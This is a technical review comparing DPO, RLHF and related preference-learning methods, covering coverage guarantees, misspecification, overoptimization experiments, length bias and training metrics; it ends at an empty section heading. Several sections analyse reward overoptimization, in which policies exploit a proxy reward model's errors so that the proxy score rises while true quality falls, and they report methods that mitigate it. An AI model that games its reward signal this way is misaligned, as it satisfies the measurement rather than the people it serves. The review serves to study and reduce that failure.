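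Xu and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, with one correct response for each prompt. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and the dataset covered only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the correct policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty on PPO's own samples.

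This is weaker evidence for RLHF than it appears. The shift from 0.11 to 0.23 multiplies the odds by 2.4. At β = 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy would shift by the same amount if the reward model gave all the alternatives the same score and that response a score just 0.09 higher. PPO probably did better because the reward model's errors were small relative to β, or because training stopped before the policy had fully exploited them. The simulation shows that RLHF can avoid a mistake that DPO makes, but not that the KL penalty generally prevents it.

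### Coverage and a stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak in both DPO and RLHF. The optimal policy's probabilities grow exponentially with the reward, so modestly overestimating a response's reward can make that response likely even if it is very rare under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability under the reference policy by up to e^10, or about 22,000.

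Their alternative starts from a measure of how well the data cover a policy. The comparisons contain responses from the reference policy, so the learned reward should be accurate on average for responses of that kind. When a new policy π produces some of them more often, it also gives more weight to their errors. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits the result:

average error under π ≤ √cov(π) · √(average squared error under π₀)

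cov(π) = average of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π

The coverage coefficient cov(π) is 1 for the reference policy, and a low coefficient means good coverage. For a policy that always gives one response, the coefficient is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. A policy that always gave response C, whose reference probability is one in a million, would have a coefficient of a million but a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats. KL therefore greatly understates how much the learned reward's errors could grow.

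The chi-squared divergence between π and π₀ equals (cov(π) − 1)/2, so penalizing it directly limits this growth. Huang and colleagues add it to the KL penalty and repeat the derivation of DPO. The resulting method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), and clips the difference between the values of this term for the two responses in a pair. The logarithm is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, where the formula that recovers rewards from the policy no longer holds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the new optimal policy can give a response at most about 11 times its probability under π₀.

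The paper proves that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any policy π* shrinks in proportion to √(cov(π*)/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The guarantee therefore requires the data to cover only one good policy, whereas existing guarantees for DPO and standard RLHF depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent. Theorists call χPO's approach pessimism because it treats responses as bad when the data provide little evidence about them.

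The guarantee requires that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the recorded responses come from the reference policy and that the model can represent χPO's ideal policy. It also requires the implicit rewards of all responses, including unrecorded ones, to stay within a fixed range. The guarantee depends heavily on this last assumption. In the three-response example, χPO's loss, like DPO's, contains only recorded responses, so it is the same for every policy of the form (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε). The limit on implicit rewards excludes the extreme cases. With a range of 1 and β = 0.1, it allows χPO to multiply a rare response's probability by about 11, but would allow DPO to multiply it by 22,000.

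A four-response example in the paper shows the effect the extra penalty can have. The reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, each of two rare responses 5% of the time, and a worthless response the remaining 40%. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. The reward model has all of this built in except which rare response is the better one. With n = 10 comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears among the 20 recorded responses, and the fitted reward may then favor the wrong one.

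If that happens, the formula for DPO's policy at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare response a 94% probability. The average true reward falls to 0.03, from 0.30 under the reference policy, and both kinds of recorded response become less likely. RLHF would produce the same policy from the same mistaken reward model. χPO's formula gives the bad response only a 26% probability, and the average true reward rises to 0.36.

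Raising β to 0.6 brings DPO to 0.34, so tuning removes most of the difference for such a small dataset. But χPO's advantage grows with the number of comparisons, n. DPO needs β above roughly 1/(2 log n) to avoid overfitting, which is still 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons. χPO can use a value near 1/√n, or 0.01, so it gives up less reward to stay near the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the model's summaries over a baseline.

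| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much less sensitive to long training and small β. However, the best results of the two methods differ by less than the variation between random seeds. Comparing them at equal β also favors χPO, since the same β holds its policy closer to the reference. And at β = 0.05, χPO's own win rate dropped after four passes, so a guarantee about the ideal solution did not prevent a decline in practice.

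Many datasets violate the requirement that responses come from the reference policy. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes a method for this case, PEPO. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified version of DPO. It gives each response the lowest probability any of these policies assigns to it, after an adjustment for each prompt, and rescales the results to sum to one. A response that gained probability by accident in only one policy therefore stays unlikely.

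PEPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover one good policy, and the method does not need to know where the responses came from. But the proof applies only when each response has its own parameter, and the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. The theorem also requires 27 policies at 95% confidence, even for a problem with one prompt and ten responses. The paper's main experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters worked best with two or three policies.

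PEPO still outperformed χPO in experiments. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B beat its starting model in 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with PEPO and 70.7% with χPO. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. The paper leaves open whether any method like DPO can have such a guarantee for general neural networks when the source of the responses is unknown.

### When a model cannot represent the right answer

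Better coverage would not make DPO and RLHF equivalent if the policy or reward model could not represent the function it has to learn. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem by assuming perfect optimization and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. They call a reward model class adequate if it contains the true reward, and a policy class adequate if it contains the policy that is optimal for that reward. They score each learned policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

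| Reward model class | Policy class | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Neither: both find the optimal policy |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| Too limited | Too limited | Either can be better |

With an adequate reward model and a limited policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the best available policy. DPO selects the available policy whose implicit rewards best predict the labels, which may not be the best one. With a limited reward model and an adequate policy, RLHF's first stage loses information that DPO keeps. When the reward model and policy are both too limited, the two methods still give equally good policies if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward differences as the policy's implicit rewards. Otherwise,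 either method can give the better policy. Shi and colleagues construct examples of both outcomes, even when the reward model is more flexible than the policy.

Collecting new comparisons during training does not always help. In online DPO, the current policy generates responses, and annotators or a scoring model compare them. Shi and colleagues give an example where the reward model is adequate but the policy is limited, and online DPO remains worse than RLHF. They also show that online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way.

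In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit rewards whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. The weights do not matter if the policy can represent the true reward, but if the policy is too limited to do so, they determine which preferences it gets wrong.

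Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it is uniform at its starting point, θ = 0. Making the first response more likely always makes the second, which is the best one, less likely.

Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this rate at θ = 1/β. With β = 1, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response is now the least likely, and the average true reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85. If almost all comparisons were instead between the first two responses, DPO would set θ to −0.5, make the best response the most likely, and raise the average to 2.20.

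With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO moves in the right direction. It starts to favor the wrong response once comparisons between the first and third responses are about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two kinds, whatever the value of β. A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the correct score differences in all these cases, and RLHF with β = 1 would then give the best response a probability of about 66%.

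DPO fails here even though the data are unlimited, the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, and DPO finds the exact minimum of its loss. Neither sampling noise nor poor coverage can therefore explain the failure. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that covering every response does not guarantee that DPO finds the best policy. Their example is deliberately more restrictive than a real language model, which has billions of parameters. But a real model still has far more possible responses than parameters, so some such restrictions must remain.

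The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra variable to the implicit reward of each recorded response. These variables can absorb differences that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty steers them toward changes that would not affect RLHF's solution. The theory holds for large β, when the policy stays near its starting point. Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The extra variables also let the loss fall without any change in the policy, so some of this gain may come from training that changes the policy less.

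### Which limitation is more likely

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities must reflect how well each partial response is likely to turn out, whereas a reward model only has to score finished responses. In their formula, the value of a partial response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the ways the reference policy might complete it. For a mathematics problem, the reward might depend only on the final answer, but from the first line, the ideal policy must favor approaches that usually lead to a correct answer.

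The argument is not conclusive, because the reward model and the policy often differ in size. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy. A reward model that much smaller could be the weaker of the two, in which case the theory may favor DPO.

Their experiments reproduced the predicted results with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The researchers took another model's harmlessness score as the true reward and used that same model as the adequate reward model. They created a limited reward model by training only the last block and output layer of a network, and a limited policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks. RLHF did better with the true reward and a limited policy, while online DPO did better with a limited reward model and a fully trainable policy. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which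 the researchers attribute to an especially weak reward model.

These experiments confirm that restricting one network changes which method performs better, but they do not show which network is weaker in ordinary training. They also used online DPO, which gets new comparisons during training, so they provide little evidence about how DPO performs on a fixed dataset.

### How much data each method needs

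RLHF may also need fewer comparisons, even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple task in which the model outputs two tokens. The first token has d features, only k of which affect the reward. A reward model fitted to have few nonzero weights can reach a squared error of about k log d / n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is 69, so DPO's error would be about 14 times as large if the constants in the two formulas were equal.

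DPO cannot get the same benefit by looking for a policy with few nonzero weights. The ideal choice of first token depends on both its reward and what the reference policy is likely to produce next, so the policy may need all d weights even if the reward depends on only a few.

The size of this advantage in practice is uncertain for several reasons:

- Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights matter in an effective reward model. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the ratio from 14 to between about 2 and 3.
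- The error of k log d / n requires a search for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. A practical method has a guarantee of only √(k log d / n).
- The lower limit on DPO's error applies when n is at least about d². With that much data, the practical method's guarantee is weaker than d/n, so it does not prove an advantage for RLHF. With 1,000 features, 10 relevant ones and a million comparisons, the two formulas give 0.008 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO.

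The practical method may still do better than its theoretical guarantee. To test the prediction on a language model, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once with DPO and once as a reward model. They used two sets of labels, one marking the better response overall and the other marking the safer response. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. With both sets of labels, the separate reward model learned more from small datasets than DPO's implicit reward did. This agrees with the theory, but Shi and colleagues did not check whether only a few features mattered, so the reward model's advantage may have another cause.

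## Experiments with a simulated judge: quality against distance from the starting model

The theory shows how training can go wrong, but not how soon this happens in a language model or how much quality suffers. To measure both, researchers need quality scores for many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Human ratings cost too much, so researchers use a large model as a simulated judge. It scores responses from every checkpoint and, in many experiments, also labels the preference pairs. Researchers then usually plot quality against KL divergence from the starting model.

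### Reward overoptimization in RLHF

Gao and colleagues introduced this design for RLHF. Their gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for the InstructGPT project. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses generated by a language model, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold reward. The labels contained no random mistakes, so any gap between the proxy and gold rewards had to come from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model.

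The study optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a lower gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, slightly more than the sponge. The gold reward is erratic on single prompts, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls.

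Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with two formulas, using d for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting model's average gold reward is zero on this scale. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

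The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning wrongly implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training. The researchers kept it despite this flaw because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

Larger proxies delayed the decline. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a was the same for every proxy size, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8, 20 nats from the starting model. Lowering b to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to 106 nats. The paper attributes b mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data.

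Increasing the proxy's training data from 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons also substantially raised the gold reward that optimization reached, but making four passes over the same 2,000 instead of one did not change it. Reward overoptimization therefore doesn't require a reward model that has memorized its comparisons through repetition. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The experiments also gave weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size.

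Most of the runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was no better. The penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

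The paper also warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting quality, while small, targeted changes can alter its behavior substantially. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. This warning matters for DPO because most comparisons between DPO and RLHF rely on plots against KL divergence.

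### The same rise and fall in DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied the design to DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − β · margin). The researchers trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, 63 combinations in all. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset, in random order.

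With all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The main graph compares runs with different values of β after one pass through the data, so it shows the effect of loosening the constraint. Adding intermediate checkpoints gave similar results. The pattern also appeared for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

β clearly affected how far each policy had moved from the starting model by the end of training, even with DPO. The proof that β has no effect when labels are one-sided applies to DPO's optimum, and training for a single pass stops long before reaching it.

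Runs with small β often peaked within the first quarter of the pass and then got worse. With 128 pairs per update, that quarter is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up during the first 150. The exact position of any one peak is uncertain because each run had only a few saved checkpoints and a win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across many runs.

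Such early peaks are hard to explain as ordinary overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training pairs. During the first pass, each update uses pairs that the model has not trained on, so on average it should lower the loss on new pairs as well as on the recorded ones, apart from any effect of posts that appear in several pairs. The early decline fits better with another explanation: the loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the data, so a policy can produce worse summaries while its loss improves.

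Quality declined less with IPO than with DPO and SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the argument for IPO's finite target margin. But IPO also ended at a lower KL divergence than the other methods for the same β, so some of its advantage may come from staying closer to the starting model, which DPO can also do with a larger β or a shorter run.

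### Similar curves, different causes

The paper fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to these win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. Apart from a constant, this second curve is Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, which involves no training. The data therefore don't distinguish the two formulas, and the good fit of the reinforcement learning formula is not strong evidence that DPO and RLHF fail in the same way.

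The formula also cannot hold over the whole range, because its value falls without limit and a win rate cannot drop below zero. Any process that first improves a model and then carries the same changes too far will produce a curve of roughly this shape. The paper warns that the causes in RLHF and DPO "may be distinct".

Graphs of RLHF show the proxy reward as well as the gold reward, and the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Graphs of DPO have no proxy curve. The natural substitute would be the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, but this is exactly β times the KL divergence. It therefore rises whenever the policy moves away from its starting point, whether the responses get better or worse, so plotting it would add no information.

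The paper suggests why small values of β are risky in DPO. In the formula for the value of a partial response, which Shi and colleagues also use, a small β gives more weight to the continuations with the highest rewards, including ones missing from the data. Suppose one continuation in a hundred has a mistaken reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 1, the partial response has a value of 0.02, close to the simple average of 0.01. At β = 0.1, the value rises to 0.54 because the rare error gets much more weight. The paper did not test this explanation separately. The formula also describes RLHF's ideal policy, so a small β carries the same risk there.

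*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used the same kind of graph, with a gold reward model as the judge instead of GPT-4. It trained models for two passes and again fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the win rates. Its modified DPO avoided overoptimization at low β by staying much closer to the reference policy.

### Why the policy's size matters more in DPO

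In the DPO experiments, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. With the same values of β, it reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models, and its output quality began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline.

Gao and colleagues found almost no such effect in RLHF. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost identical. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

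The difference probably arises because DPO's policy is also its reward model. In RLHF, developers can enlarge the policy without changing the reward model or its errors. Enlarging a DPO policy also enlarges the network that learns the preferences. The effect of policy size in DPO should therefore be compared with the effect of reward model size in Gao and colleagues' study, where larger reward models also delayed the decline.

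This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. In the DPO experiments, all three models used the same learning rate, which may have moved the smallest one too far for reasons unrelated to how well it learned the preferences. Optimizing policies of several sizes against the implicit reward of a single DPO model could separate the two effects.

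### Length

Both failures can make answers too long. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. DPO can also amplify a preference for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* cites earlier work in which DPO models kept writing longer responses during training after their win rates had stopped improving.

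Adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the decline in win rate. The correction changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. DPO must therefore have been exploiting other features besides length.

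The paper also measured how much of the implicit reward length can explain. For responses that each model wrote to new prompts, it fitted a straight line,

log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = γ · length of y + error

and recorded R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. R² was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. It was also higher for models of every size when the constraint kept them closer to the reference policy. The paper's hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on simple features such as length.

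Some of this correlation between length and log-ratio would appear even if the policy had no preference for length. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, which are positive on average when the policy itself wrote the response. If each token contributes 0.1 nats, a 30-token summary has a log-ratio of 3 and a 50-token summary has one of 5. The differences between models are therefore more informative than a high R² for any one of them.

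### Peaks and endpoints in newer experiments

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports DPO experiments under conditions that remove two common explanations for its failures. The starting model wrote both responses in every pair, so the data matched the reference policy. Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, labeled the pairs by always preferring the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no random errors. The same reward model also judged the results.

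DPO's summaries still got worse as training continued. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did better after training on 100,000 of the dataset's 278,496 pairs than after training on all of them. The decline again came within a single pass through the data. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO may overfit to the prompts, which recur more often than the pairs do, but they did not test this.

They explain overoptimization in RLHF differently. The reward model learns from responses written by the starting model. If it cannot represent the true preferences exactly, its best approximation for those responses will usually not be the best one for responses the policy writes later. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting model would not correct this. In a small simulation with a two-dimensional action and a deliberately simple reward model, the reward model became less accurate as the policy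 moved away from the starting model, and the true reward rose and then fell.

Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO gave better results with small preference datasets, and RLHF with larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' theoretical result that a separate reward model has an advantage when comparisons are scarce. However, the test used only one random seed, and a reward model that predicts labels better can still lead to a worse policy once optimization exploits its errors.

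*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports each method's best and final win rates against human-written summaries. The experiments again used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the TL;DR summarization task and Skywork as the judge. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, Dr.GRPO, generates eight responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

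| Method | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 15.7% |
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (Dr.GRPO) | 55.8% | 21.0% |

Reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak than DPO but then lost 87% of its improvement over the starting model, while DPO lost 8%. The difference between the peaks is small, given that the standard deviation for reinforcement learning was 2.0 points over three seeds and the paper gives none for DPO. The difference at the end is far too large to be noise.

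As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward model's agreement with Skywork on pairs of the policy's own responses dropped toward 50%, which is chance. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed. This is direct evidence that the policy had begun producing responses on which the proxy was no longer accurate.

The collapse depends on the model, the task and the settings. Other policies in the same study finished well above their starting points after reinforcement learning on summaries:

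| Policy | Starting win rate | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |

However, both Qwen models finished below their starting points on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. Ackermann and colleagues had obtained a final win rate of 62.9% for Pythia 1B on summaries, using PPO, the same judge and a different KL penalty, so even this model does not always collapse.

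DPO's decline is not always mild, either. Ono and colleagues tried several values of β and reported results for the best one. Huang and colleagues used a similar task and a model of the same size, and DPO's win rate collapsed when β was very small. The 2026 comparison therefore shows that a well-tuned DPO run can keep most of its gains where a reinforcement-learning run loses them, but not that DPO is always safer.

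More synthetic data did not solve the problem for RLHF. Ono and colleagues increased the number of pairs for training the proxy from 116,000 to 2.3 million by generating new responses to the same prompts. Beyond about a million pairs, the proxy began to overfit, which made the policies trained against it worse.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then optimized each version against a set of learned reward models. They used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. They report that a larger β led to more reward hacking in the second stage, with their damage score rising from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

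This result is weak evidence for several reasons:

- With only three values of β, a perfectly increasing order occurs by chance one time in six.
- The strength of the penalty in the later stage also depended on β, so the experiment did not vary the DPO stage alone.
- The damage score comes from a gap between proxy and true reward after dividing each by its starting value. In the run with the lowest β, this gap swung to about −3 million. That could happen if the model solved none of the first batch of problems and about a third of a later one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.
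- The proposed explanation is that a larger β makes the DPO model's responses less varied. But the three DPO models had nearly identical entropy, a measure of this variety, at 0.81 to 0.82.

### The judge's own errors

The choice of judge can change a win rate more than the choice of training method does. Ono and colleagues rejudged some of their summarization policies with two other models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3 27B. The policy trained with their own improved method had a win rate of 60.0% with Skywork, 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Gemma. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had win rates of 21.0%, 28.6% and 13.3%, respectively. The improved method had the higher win rate with every judge, but a policy's win rate varied by up to 35 points between judges. The researchers did not repeat this test for DPO, so its 3.5-point deficit at the peak might disappear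 with a different judge.

Ackermann and colleagues give an example in which the judge, Skywork, seems plainly wrong. A Reddit user worried that the family dog had eaten a bar of chocolate, although the dog was acting normally. The DPO summary said that the user had left the chocolate out for the dog and added, "She's not acting like she's acting normally." Skywork scored this summary −9.75, higher than the −12.7 it gave a human-written summary that described the situation correctly. A method that learns to write summaries that Skywork scores highly would count as improving here, even if readers disagreed.

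The judge's errors can also affect the two methods differently. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture and had related training data, so they may share some mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both rewards, and the experiment underestimates the damage. In the original DPO curves, people labeled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. A policy that learned the labelers' preferences where they differ from GPT-4's would win less often without getting worse by the labelers' standards, so some of the decline may come from the change of judge. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this problem by using Skywork both to label the pairs and to judge the results, and DPO still declined with longer training.

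## Measurements during DPO training: margins, probabilities and ranking accuracy

Measuring win rates requires new answers and a judge, so developers usually monitor a DPO run with metrics that are easier to compute from the recorded responses. The training program computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference policy. From these it can calculate the loss, the margin, the implicit rewards and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The same calculation on pairs kept out of training gives a held-out loss and accuracy.

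Margins and ranking accuracy can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, as in the Linux example. The following table uses invented probabilities for a single prompt, with β = 1.

| | Start | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 30% | 36% | 15% |
| Rejected response | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| All other responses | 50% | 56% | 84% |
| Margin (nats) | 0 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
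| Loss | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Between the early and late checkpoints, the probability of the chosen response falls by more than half. The probability of the rejected response falls further, to an eighth of its earlier value, so the margin still doubles and the loss falls by two thirds. Accuracy on the pair is 100% at both checkpoints.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in real training logs. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The margin therefore grew by 117 nats while a typical chosen response became e^61 times less likely. A thousand passes is far more than would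 be used to train a product, but more than half of the fall in the chosen responses' log-probability happened in the first hundred.

### Two kinds of accuracy

The accuracy logged during DPO training is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The implicit reward measures how much the policy's probability of a response has changed since the start of training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) instead study ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because the policy's probabilities determine what the model writes.

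In the Linux example, the reference policy favors the refusal by 2 nats. At a margin of 1.5, the pair counts as correct in the training log, but the policy is still more likely to refuse than to give the useful reply. The ranking flips only when the margin passes 2. In general, if the reference policy favors the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss is below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.60 for c = 2, 0.13 for c = 20 and 0.007 for c = 50. Gaps of tens of nats are not unusual when whole responses have log-probabilities around −250.

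Released models have low ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured 42% for the DPO versions of both Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B on comparisons from AlpacaFarm. Because longer texts are usually less probable whatever their quality, the researchers also corrected for length, which raised the figures to 54% and 53%, respectively. They calculated that a policy that optimized the DPO objective perfectly would typically reach 99% without the correction.

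That ideal figure depends on nearly unanimous labels. Where all the raters agreed, the calculation replaces 100% with a number just below it, which allows very wide margins. If 80% of people prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the ideal margin is 13.9 nats, so even a perfect policy would favor the rejected response if the reference policy had favored it by 20 nats. Low ranking accuracy therefore reflects the reference policy more than overfitting. Chen and colleagues also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

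### Few rankings change before held-out loss turns

Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In a five-pass run with Pythia 2.8B, training loss fell steadily, mostly because margins widened on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly. When held-out loss reached its lowest point, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked incorrectly had flipped to the correct order. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until much later, long after held-out loss had started rising. A developer who stops training at the lowest held-out loss therefore gets a policy that ranks the responses in the preference data much as the reference policy did.

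Rising held-out loss is a standard sign of overfitting, but the loss can rise without the model making more mistakes. Suppose the model picks the right response in 80% of held-out pairs and predicts each pick with 80% confidence, for an average loss of 0.50. If its margins widen until it predicts every pick with 99% confidence, accuracy is still 80%, but the average loss rises to 0.93 because each wrong pick now has a loss of 4.6. One-sided labels encourage this overconfidence. If held-out accuracy falls as well, the model has also learned something false about which responses people prefer.

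### Likelihood displacement

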